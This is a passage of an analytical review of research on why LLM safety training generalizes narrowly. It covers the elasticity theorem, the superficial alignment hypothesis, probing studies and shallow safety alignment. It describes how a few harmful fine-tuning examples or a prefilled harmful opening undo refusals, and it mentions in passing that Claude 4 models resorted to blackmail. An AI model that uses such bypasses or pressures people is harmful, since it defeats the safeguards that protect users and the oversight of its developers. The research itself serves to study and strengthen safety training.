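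Real datasets have both problems. Ettinger and colleagues included about 753,000 examples from one collection of math problems, but these cover only about 47,000 distinct problems, each repeated 16 times with different solutions. In a draft set of 57,819 chat prompts for reinforcement learning, they found that a fictional character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, so they limited each character to ten mentions. The gap that Kutasov and colleagues blamed for blackmail by Claude 4 models was also a gap in coverage.

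Small datasets can have large effects. A thousand examples can be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant, as the next section discusses, and in some experiments described later, small, varied datasets worked better than much larger uniform ones.

### The elasticity theorem

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to derive the fragility of alignment from the gap in volume between pretraining and post-training data. They call a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its earlier state "elasticity", by analogy with a stretched spring.

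Their argument treats training as compression. A model that predicts text can also compress it, because likely tokens can have short codes. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The compressed length of a text is

$$-\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

which is the pretraining loss from earlier in different units. If a model tends to decline requests for patient records, it can compress a transcript of such a refusal into few bits. If it loses that tendency, the transcript takes more bits.

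Next, Ji and colleagues replace the model with an idealized compressor that uses one codebook for everything. They represent each dataset $D_i$ as a tree of possible texts, with a probability for each branch, and cut the tree off at the depth that a model of a given size could store. The codebook is the average of the trees, weighted by the sizes of the datasets:

$$p^{D} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

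There are three datasets. $D_1$ is the pretraining data, $D_2$ is the alignment data and $D_3$ is a small dataset that perturbs the model later, such as a few hundred harmful replies. The argument uses two ratios, $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$, which is very large, and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, which is very small. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the codebook compresses the pretraining and alignment data, the theorem states that as $D_3$ grows,

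$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues interpret this to mean that later training degrades the model's fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less under the same pull.

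With $10^{13}$ tokens of pretraining data and $10^9$ of alignment data, $k$ is 10,000. According to the theorem, compression of the alignment data then changes about 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. If the perturbing dataset has $10^7$ tokens, $l$ is 0.01, and the formulas in the proof put the total change at around $10^{-10}$ for the pretraining data and $10^{-6}$ for the alignment data, up to a constant. Both changes are tiny despite the huge ratio, and both shrink as $k$ grows. With ten times as much pretraining data, the ratio would be ten times larger, but compression of the alignment data would change a tenth as fast. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a larger volume gap makes alignment easier to destroy.

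The direction of the change is a more serious problem. The paper defines $\gamma$ so that a higher value means better compression, then describes a lower value as better, and the theorem states that both values rise. A short calculation from the proof's own assumptions gives a different answer. Let $X_i$ be the relative weight that dataset $D_i$ puts on a given text. The proof assumes that these weights are independent, follow the same distribution and average 1. Apart from a constant, $\gamma_j$ is then the average of $X_j \log\frac{kX_1 + X_2 + lX_3}{k+1+l}$, and its slope at $l = 0$ is

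$$r_j = E\left[\frac{X_j X_3}{kX_1 + X_2}\right] - \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If we multiply the first slope by $k$ and add the second, the fraction cancels:

$$k r_1 + r_2 = E[X_3] - 1 = 0$$

Hence $r_2 = -k r_1$. The factor of $k$ is right, but the two values must have opposite signs. The proof gives them the same sign because its calculation of $r_1$ drops a term as large as the answer. When $k$ is large, the pretraining data compresses slightly worse and the alignment data slightly better, because an unrelated third dataset dilutes the pretraining data that dominates the codebook. But harmful fine-tuning directly opposes the alignment data, and the theorem's assumption of independence rules this out. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that later training damages alignment, and the case for elasticity has to rest on the experiments.

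### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, "resistance", is that it's easier to move a model back toward its pretrained state than further from it. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, one of them about safety, and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They had each checkpoint answer a set of new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers, which continues the fine-tuning, and later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers, which reverses it.

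The training loss was lower in the reverse direction in all 27 comparisons. In one of the clearer cases, between the first and second checkpoints of Llama2-7B on general instructions, it was 0.159 in reverse and 0.202 forward. On the safety data the differences were often very small, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama2-13B. But the two directions use different texts. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers, the loss on those answers will be lower whether or not the model tends to return to its earlier behavior.

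The second prediction, "rebound", is that the further fine-tuning has moved a model, the faster it goes back. To test this, the researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. One experiment used film reviews with a positive or negative tone, and the other used safe or unsafe replies. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a little negative training and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off.

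Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger the model, the faster its scores fell at first and the more slowly they fell afterwards. A model with 72 billion parameters also rebounded. More pretraining had a similar effect in TinyLlama, a small model with public pretraining checkpoints. The researchers compared checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and in a further experiment at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion.

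These results support the worry that more capable models lose their safety training more easily, but they don't show that the volume gap is the reason. In the theorem, more pretraining data makes the alignment data change more slowly, whereas the TinyLlama scores fell faster. A model with more parameters or more pretraining may just learn faster from any hundred examples, including bad ones. The scores also measured tone and safety, not how close a model had come to its pretrained state. A falling score could mean that the model was returning to its old behavior, or that it was learning the new examples. (A higher starting score leaves more room to fall, but this wouldn't explain why the models with the most positive training ended up worst.)

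Ji and colleagues also ran the film review experiment in reverse, with negative training first and positive second, and found the same pattern. So elasticity, if it's real, isn't specific to good behavior, and a small amount of good training should undo bad fine-tuning just as easily.

### Joint and sequential training

The theorem also assumes that the model compresses all the datasets at once, but real models are trained on them in sequence. If a finished model were an average of its datasets weighted by size, $10^9$ tokens of alignment data would get about one ten-thousandth of the weight, and the model would nearly always continue a user's request as if it were a web page. Chat models nearly always answer the request, so post-training must have far more weight than its share of the tokens.

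Part of the reason may be that a chat request looks different from a web page, which lets the model follow the post-training data in chat and the pretraining data elsewhere. In that case, the influence of each dataset depends on how much it contains about situations like the current one. Post-training could easily dominate in ordinary chat and contribute almost nothing when the model has a database and a list of tools, even though the overall ratio $k$ would be the same in both cases.

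Pretraining could plausibly take over in unfamiliar situations this way, but Ji and colleagues' theorem and rebound experiments concern whether behavior persists through further training, not how broadly it generalizes. A model that refuses a request in English and complies in Swahili has had no further training between the two. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to assume a particular statistical distribution for the data and lacked the resources to test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

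### What the volume gap can explain

The volume gap alone doesn't explain why some post-trained behavior is narrow, because other behaviors trained on little data compared with pretraining generalize well. Answering a request instead of continuing its text is mostly a product of post-training, and the models that Aziz and colleagues tested still answered most harmless requests in low-resource languages. English-only training against toxic language also carried over to 17 languages.

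Scarce data may still explain why refusal generalizes narrowly, because refusal is rare within post-training, whatever the ratio of post-training to pretraining data. Nearly every post-training example teaches a model to answer, while only about 4 percent of the Olmo 3 examples concern safety. Researchers could test this explanation by adding safety examples without adding new types of situation, then measuring behavior in situations outside the training data.

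Volume can also affect breadth indirectly, through rare situations. Imagine a situation that comes up once in a million texts. Pretraining on 6 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, would include it about 6,000 times. If a developer drew 89,642 safety examples at random from a pool where it was equally rare, the chance of getting even one would be

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{89{,}642} \approx 0.09$$

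A model could therefore read about such a situation thousands of times and never practice acting in it. But this calculation assumes that examples are sampled at random, and developers can choose them. The Olmo 3 safety set is large enough to hold about 900 examples of each of a hundred types of situation, and adding ten examples of a rare type would barely change the set's size.

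## The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. Alignment, by which they mean post-training in general, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, post-training selects the helpful reply from the many ways a base model might continue a request. Small sets of examples can therefore work well, because post-training has little left to teach.

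The superficial alignment hypothesis is a claim about where a model's abilities come from. Using it to explain why post-trained behavior fails in new situations requires the further assumption that superficial behavior is also narrow, and the evidence for that assumption is much weaker.

### A thousand examples

If post-training only selects a format, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), without preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the requests as much as they could but kept all the replies in the same helpful-assistant style.

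Crowd workers then compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of the leading products of spring 2023. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, Claude's 46 percent and Google's Bard's 58 percent. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as much data from the same source did not improve results, but training on varied prompts worked better than training on an equal number of "how to" questions.

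Zhou and colleagues also ran small tests on unfamiliar requests. Twenty prompts, including one for a stand-up routine about a power company, had no counterpart in the training data. The model handled 80 percent of these acceptably, compared with 88 percent in a general sample of 50. It had more trouble with conversation, since every training example had a single request and a single reply. Within three exchanges, it had failed to follow the prompt in six of ten test conversations. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

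Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the assistant partly or fully declining a request. The model replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended a drug and explained how to dose it. These samples are small, and without the base model's results on the same prompts we can't tell how much the 13 examples contributed.

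### Token choices in base and tuned models

A thousand examples might still teach a model something new, so this experiment supports the hypothesis only indirectly. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base models with their post-trained versions token by token. They had the post-trained model write a reply, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen.

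For Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. The other two pairs of models gave similar results. In a reply about dog breeds, the two models agreed on the answer itself ("Chihuahua") and on facts such as the dog's weight. Overall, the models disagreed mostly on what Lin and colleagues call stylistic tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and on words from refusals and safety warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

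Counting tokens makes post-training look less important for refusals than it is. Suppose a reply to the patient request starts with "I cannot share these records" and spends another 60 tokens on confidentiality. The base model might disagree about a single token near the start and agree with everything after it, for a score of over 98 percent. But that one token decides whether the patients' names come out. The base model always sees the refusal so far, so the comparison shows how well it can continue a refusal, not whether it would have begun one. It makes sense to call "cannot" a matter of style in an answer about dogs. In an answer to a harmful request, it's most of the behavior. (The shifts were also larger early in the reply, which the next section takes up.)

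Lin and colleagues then tried replacing post-training with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and as few as three fixed example exchanges in front of each request to a base model. In one of the examples, the user asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. On 1,000 instructions from nine datasets, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B with this prompt matched or beat their post-trained versions. The scores covered safety as well as helpfulness, clarity and other qualities.

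A base model can act much like an assistant if the prompt shows it how. This doesn't mean that post-training works the same way as a prompt, or that the two would produce the same behavior in situations far from the examples.

### Gains that continue with more data

If pretraining supplies the ability and post-training only the style, performance should stop improving once the model has learned the style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that it often doesn't. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples or so of math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

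$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

with a different constant $b$ for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. (Such a curve can't continue forever, because accuracy stops at 100 percent.)

They also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly leveled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. They support this with a correlation between total mistakes and reasoning errors, which had an $r^2$ of 0.98 for Llama-3 8B on math. But the $r^2$ for formatting errors was 0.93, and both correlations come from only four levels of training, so the separate error counts are better evidence.

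Another of their experiments casts doubt on how the original evidence was scored. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 math problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the LIMA version got 14.7 percent right and the math version 46.5 percent. When GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4 percent of the time and the math version 0.24 percent. A few examples will look sufficient to a judge that rewards a pleasant style, because they teach style.

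Nathan Lambert raised a similar objection in a 2025 text on reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Both objections apply to the stronger version of the hypothesis, in which a handful of examples brings out everything a model can do. They don't show that the extra examples teach a new ability rather than making an existing one more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that models might be learning to apply their reasoning more effectively.

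For value-driven behavior, it matters whether acting well is more like formatting or reasoning. Declining an openly harmful request could be close to following a format. Recognizing that a user asking about a dog plans to drug it takes inference, and LIMA did worse on prompts like that. If this pattern is general, training on a few examples could make a model look safe on obvious requests long before it is safe on subtle ones.

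Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest. At each position a model computes a list of numbers $h_t$, and a final layer $W$ turns it into a score for every possible next token, $l_t = Wh_t$. They froze the rest of the base model and trained only a change to $W$, to bring the base model's output as close as possible to the post-trained model's. They count whatever this change captures as superficial, because it restyles the output without affecting how the model processes the text. The change wasn't enough for good performance on the math benchmark GSM8K, so by this definition post-training for reasoning is more than superficial.

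### Task complexity

These disputes are partly about words, since the original hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced them with a quantity. A task $T$ consists of a distribution $p$ of inputs and a rule $S$ for scoring outputs. A program $P$ that can use a model's weights $\theta$ has the average score

$$\text{score}_T(P_\theta) = E_{x \sim p}\big[S(x, P_\theta(x))\big]$$

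The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Suppose we want a program that gets 70 percent of grade-school math problems right. Without a model, the program has to contain everything needed to read English and work out the steps, so it will be very long. With a pretrained model, it may only need to show the model what an answer looks like. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that require very long programs without a pretrained model require only short ones with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how the score rises with program length, rather than setting a limit for what counts as short.

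No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so they built many programs and kept the best for each length. Some contained only a prompt. Others contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. A third kind contained a small set of extra weights to add to the model. They compressed prompts and examples using the model itself, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. A program's length included its own code but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

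These three kinds of program match three arguments for the hypothesis, which are that adapting a model takes few examples, few changed weights or just a good prompt. Prompts mostly gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, examples at medium lengths and extra weights at the longest.

The programs could be very short. Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2 percent. If this was one of the prompt-based programs, 3,704 of those bits were code, which leaves about 80 bytes for the compressed prompt. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Following precise formatting instructions took longer programs, and the best scores required a little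 over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

Because the definition includes a target score, it is also consistent with the result on continued gains. A 151-kilobyte program raised the larger Olmo 3 model's score on GSM8K to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs barely improved on that. Good performance can therefore require little information even if the best possible performance requires a great deal. They also argue, against Chen and colleagues, that there is no reason to count only changes to the output layer as superficial. When they retrained only that layer, the programs were neither short nor accurate, so it was a poor way to draw out what the model could do.

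Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Pretraining made good scores possible. The best GSM8K score they could get from the smaller Olmo 3 model rose from 1.1 percent with random weights to 67.6 percent after pretraining. But reaching that score took a program of about 5 million bits, and reaching SmolLM3's best score took one of 50 billion bits, or roughly 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further improvement, so the length needed fell by a factor of about 500 for Olmo 3 and 5 million for SmolLM3. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, so it did more than make the old maximum easier to reach.

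All these lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. The post-training data of both model families also included material for GSM8K and the instruction-following benchmark, which could explain part of the reduction, so the researchers repeated the comparison on translation and a sentence-reasoning task. They could not measure how long a program would need to be without any model, so the claim that these tasks are very complex without one is an assumption, though a safe one.

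### Representation and readout

The hypothesis also suggests that post-training should leave a model's internal representations mostly intact and change how the model turns them into an answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. In the main task, the models judged whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The correct answer is known for every text, and finding it doesn't depend on remembering facts.

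Laubrock compared the models' answers with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' activations. Both received a sensitivity score based on the AUC from earlier:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$$

Here $z$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Guessing gives a score of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives a score of about 1. A negative score means the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

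The median score of the probes was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Most of the models' answers were near zero, and many were well below it. On the newspaper segments, post-trained Qwen3-8B scored −1.01. Post-training lowered the answers' scores in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34. (Simple word counts separated the texts about as well as the probes did, so the models were missing something fairly obvious.)

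Post-training had the opposite effect in a second task, where the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could tell true from false almost perfectly before and after post-training. The base version of Apertus, an open model, ranked the statements backwards, with a score of −0.88. SFT raised its score to 4.54, the highest possible, and raised OLMo 2's from 0.80 to 3.36.

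The SFT data may explain the difference. In the data for OLMo 2, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true and none to judge whether a text was written by an AI. This would fit the coverage explanation, although the search could have missed requests with unusual wording.

To find where the change occurs, Laubrock ran the same prompt through a base model and its fine-tuned version and copied internal states from one to the other. In the middle of the network, copying the fine-tuned states for the words of the text left the Apertus base model's score on the textbook summaries at 0.43. Copying the states for the question and answer cue after the text lowered it to −0.42. The reverse swap raised the fine-tuned model's score from −0.04 to 0.41. By that depth, the two versions had interchangeable representations of the text but differed in how they used it to answer.

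The separation was less clean earlier in the network. The representation of the text accounted for part of the difference in Apertus and up to 82 percent of it for negated statements in OLMo 2. Laubrock also joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, the score on the textbook summaries fell to −0.50. So the responsible weights were not only near the output, which is another reason not to equate "superficial" with the output layer. Their exact location is uncertain because the joined models sometimes scored outside the range of the two originals.

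Laubrock considers the results partial support for the hypothesis. The results also make it more plausible that a model could represent the harm in a request and still not refuse, as Rodríguez and colleagues found when they gave models tools. But neither task involved values, and a post-trained model's failure to use what it represents on an ordinary question isn't evidence of narrow generalization.

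### From "superficial" to "narrow"

If the hypothesis is right, post-training mostly brings out what pretraining taught. We could read this in two ways, which have opposite implications for how broadly post-trained behavior generalizes.

On one reading of the hypothesis, post-training points the model to an ability it already has, such as judging whether a request would harm someone. The behavior could then generalize as broadly as the ability. A thousand chat examples might be enough to cover tasks with databases and emails too, because the model already recognizes harm there. On the other reading, post-training selects a format, such as a polite chat reply that sometimes contains a refusal. When the format changes, nothing selects the refusal, and the model falls back on its pretraining prior.

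In the matched test described earlier, the pointing account predicts that behavior will drop about as much as knowledge does ($\Delta_B \approx \Delta_K$). If a model's correct judgments fell from 95 percent in chat to 85 percent with tools, its correct refusals should also fall by about 10 points. More examples of refusing with tools would help little, because most remaining failures would come from misjudging the request. The format account predicts that behavior will drop more than knowledge does ($\Delta_B > \Delta_K$). Correct refusals might fall to 30 percent while correct judgments fall only to 85 percent, and a few examples of refusing with tools should recover most of the loss.

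Existing results support each account for different behaviors. The drop in refusals when models receive tools fits the format account. LIMA's improvement after training on 30 dialogues also fits it, although LIMA had already handled 27 of 42 turns acceptably with no conversations in its fine-tuning data. English-only training against toxic language carried over to 17 languages, as the pointing account predicts. Calling alignment "superficial" is compatible with all of these results, so it can't explain why only some behaviors carry over.

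Task complexity doesn't show how broadly a behavior generalizes either, because it depends on the score on a single distribution of inputs. A model that handles patient records could be given the prompt "Decline requests that would expose private information," or the prompt "If a user asks for patients' names, say that the records are confidential." Both are short, and both could score nearly 100 percent on chat requests for names. But if the model has a database and reads an email asking it to export the diagnoses, only the first prompt clearly applies. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure safety behavior, or whether a program that works on one distribution still works after a shift. Under their definition, one could test the effect of a shift by running the same program on a new distribution $p'$ and comparing the scores.

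Laubrock ran a training experiment that bears on breadth, though it again tested authorship instead of values. Laubrock fine-tuned several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some copies also received 1,994 judgments of whether a news article was written by a person or an AI, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the $d'$ of their answers on three kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

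| Test texts | No judgments added | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

With correct labels, the behavior carried over to articles from another newspaper, to texts by AI models that had written none of the training articles, and even to textbook summaries. On chat messages, it made the answers worse than guessing. A probe trained on the chat messages could still tell the two kinds apart about as well as before, so the model hadn't lost the relevant information.

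To find out what the fine-tuned model's answers were based on, Laubrock used the base model's activations to train a probe to detect AI writing in news articles, then applied it to the chat messages. The probe tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, because the features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chat. The fine-tuned model's answers had a correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels.

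This looks like pointing, because the training connected the answer to something the base model already represented. The behavior was as broad as that representation, even where the representation was misleading. The training had connected the answer to the features of AI-written news, when the intended target was AI authorship in general. Examples of refusals could go wrong in the same way. They might connect refusing to the model's representation of who would be harmed, or to its representation of what a forbidden chat message looks like. Pretraining could supply both representations, and a safety dataset containing only chat messages may not determine which one the model uses.

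## Safety training that acts on the first few output tokens

Lin and colleagues compared base and post-trained models token by token and found that they disagree most near the start of a reply. According to the shallow alignment account, safety training mainly changes the model's predictions for those first few tokens and leaves later predictions much as they were after pretraining. A model would then refuse because its reply begins with a refusal, and it would have little tendency to stop once it had begun to comply.

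### Divergence at each position

To write a reply, a model picks one token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token a model generates affects the ones after it. If a reply to the patient request starts with "I cannot", a sentence about confidentiality will probably follow, but if it starts with "The first patient", the next words will probably be a name.

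To measure how much two models differ at one position, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the safety-trained model assigns probability $P(v)$ to token $v$ and the base model assigns $Q(v)$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose only "I" and "The" are possible as the first token. If the base model gives them 5 and 95 percent and the safety-trained model gives them 95 and 5, the divergence is about 2.65. If, at a later position, one model gives two possible tokens 55 and 45 percent and the other gives them 60 and 40, the divergence is about 0.005.

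Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" and measured this divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They collected answers to 330 harmful instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused them, then ran both versions of each model over these answers. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

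Lin and colleagues compared base and chat models on the chat model's own replies, which for harmful requests are mostly refusals. Qi and colleagues instead compared them on harmful answers, and found that once a reply has started to comply, a chat model continues it roughly as the base model would. As they supplied more of the harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

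### Refusals in base models

Chat models begin their refusals with only a few phrases. Given the same 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues began the replies of the base models, which have had no safety training, with such phrases and let the models write the rest. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful.

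| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When given the longest refusal opening, the base models were about as safe as the chat models, which gave harmful replies 0 and 2.1 percent of the time with no opening supplied. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely then comply. Safety training could therefore get nearly all its measured effect by making such openings more likely.

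Neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nor reinforcement learning discourages a model from learning safe behavior only in its first few output tokens. Hardly anyone writes an SFT example in which the reply starts to comply with a harmful request, such as giving out patients' names, and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a reply that starts badly, so there is almost nothing to penalize. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0, but would give the rest of the answer a probability of 1 if it followed that token. The probability of the whole answer is $0 \times 1 = 0$, which looks perfectly safe, even though training has changed only the probability of the first token.

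But the base models didn't have to decide whether to refuse, which is the hardest part, because every request was harmful and every reply was started for them with a refusal. A model that began all its replies with "I cannot" would also refuse to give a cake recipe. A chat model has to work out from the request whether to refuse before it writes anything. So a change that shows up in only a few output tokens may still depend on a lot of processing, and the range of requests that trigger it may be broad or narrow.

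### Two remedies

Qi and colleagues' first remedy was to train on the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the model to refuse immediately, and half the time to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. For the patient request, an example of the second kind might read "The first patient is I cannot share these records." Ordinary safety data doesn't include such examples because nobody would write them naturally. The researchers also mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behavior from changing.

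They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat. When a reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to give a harmful reply 42.1 percent of the time and the retrained model 2.8 percent. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0 and 4.5 percent. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The retrained model also did better in two tests that didn't start from a partial answer. In one, which varied the settings for picking tokens at random, the share of harmful replies to the 330 instructions fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent.

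Divergence from the base model at later tokens also rose. In the published version of the paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) caution that this rise alone wouldn't show an improvement, because KL divergence measures how much two models differ, not which is safer.

The second remedy protects the opening during further training. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies went from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six training steps, and the first few tokens changed most. They therefore multiplied the gradient at each position $t$ by

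$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being fine-tuned, and $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. At the start the two models are the same, so $\Delta_t = 0$ and $w_t = 1$. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, $w_t$ falls to about 0.02 when $\beta_t = 2$, which nearly stops further change, but only to 0.89 when $\beta_t = 0.1$. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

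After full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies was 88.9 percent with the ordinary loss and 4.6 percent with the constrained one. The constraint also helped when the data was harmless. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4 percent with the ordinary loss and 3.2 percent with the constrained one, and the constraint made the summaries only slightly worse. It reduced performance more on grade-school math, where accuracy was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent.

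Holding the first five tokens nearly fixed preserved most refusals, which is strong evidence that those tokens matter. But like the elasticity theorem, this result is about whether existing behavior persists. The constraint doesn't make a model refuse in settings where it didn't refuse before.

### The gradient argument

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason why safety training acts mostly on early tokens. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict how it continues. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to how wrong the predictions are, so the later tokens of a refusal change the weights very little.

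They assume that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives the next token in the training text a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. To follow the derivation, let $z_i$ be the model's score for token $i$, which it converts into a probability $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A small change in the scores changes the probabilities through the matrix

$$A = \text{diag}(p) - pp^T$$

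which has $p_i(1 - p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_i p_j$ elsewhere. The size of this matrix, $\|A\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and its square also equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $A$ all lie between 0 and 1, so their squares add up to no more than they do themselves. Their sum is the trace of $A$, the total of its diagonal, and therefore

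$$\|A\|_F^2 \leq \text{tr}(A) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \leq 1 - (1 - \epsilon)^2 < 2\epsilon$$

The weights $\theta$ affect the probabilities only by way of the scores. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores, the chain rule gives

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p\| \leq \|A\|_F \, \|\nabla_\theta\, z\| < C(2\epsilon)^{1/2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the base model assigns at least 98 percent probability to each later token, and the bound is $C \times \sqrt{0.04} = 0.2C$. Lyu and colleagues show that if the training steps are small enough, the probabilities of later tokens stay close to the base model's throughout SFT or direct preference optimization.

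Real base models are much less certain. On 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers, the token probabilities assigned by Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$.

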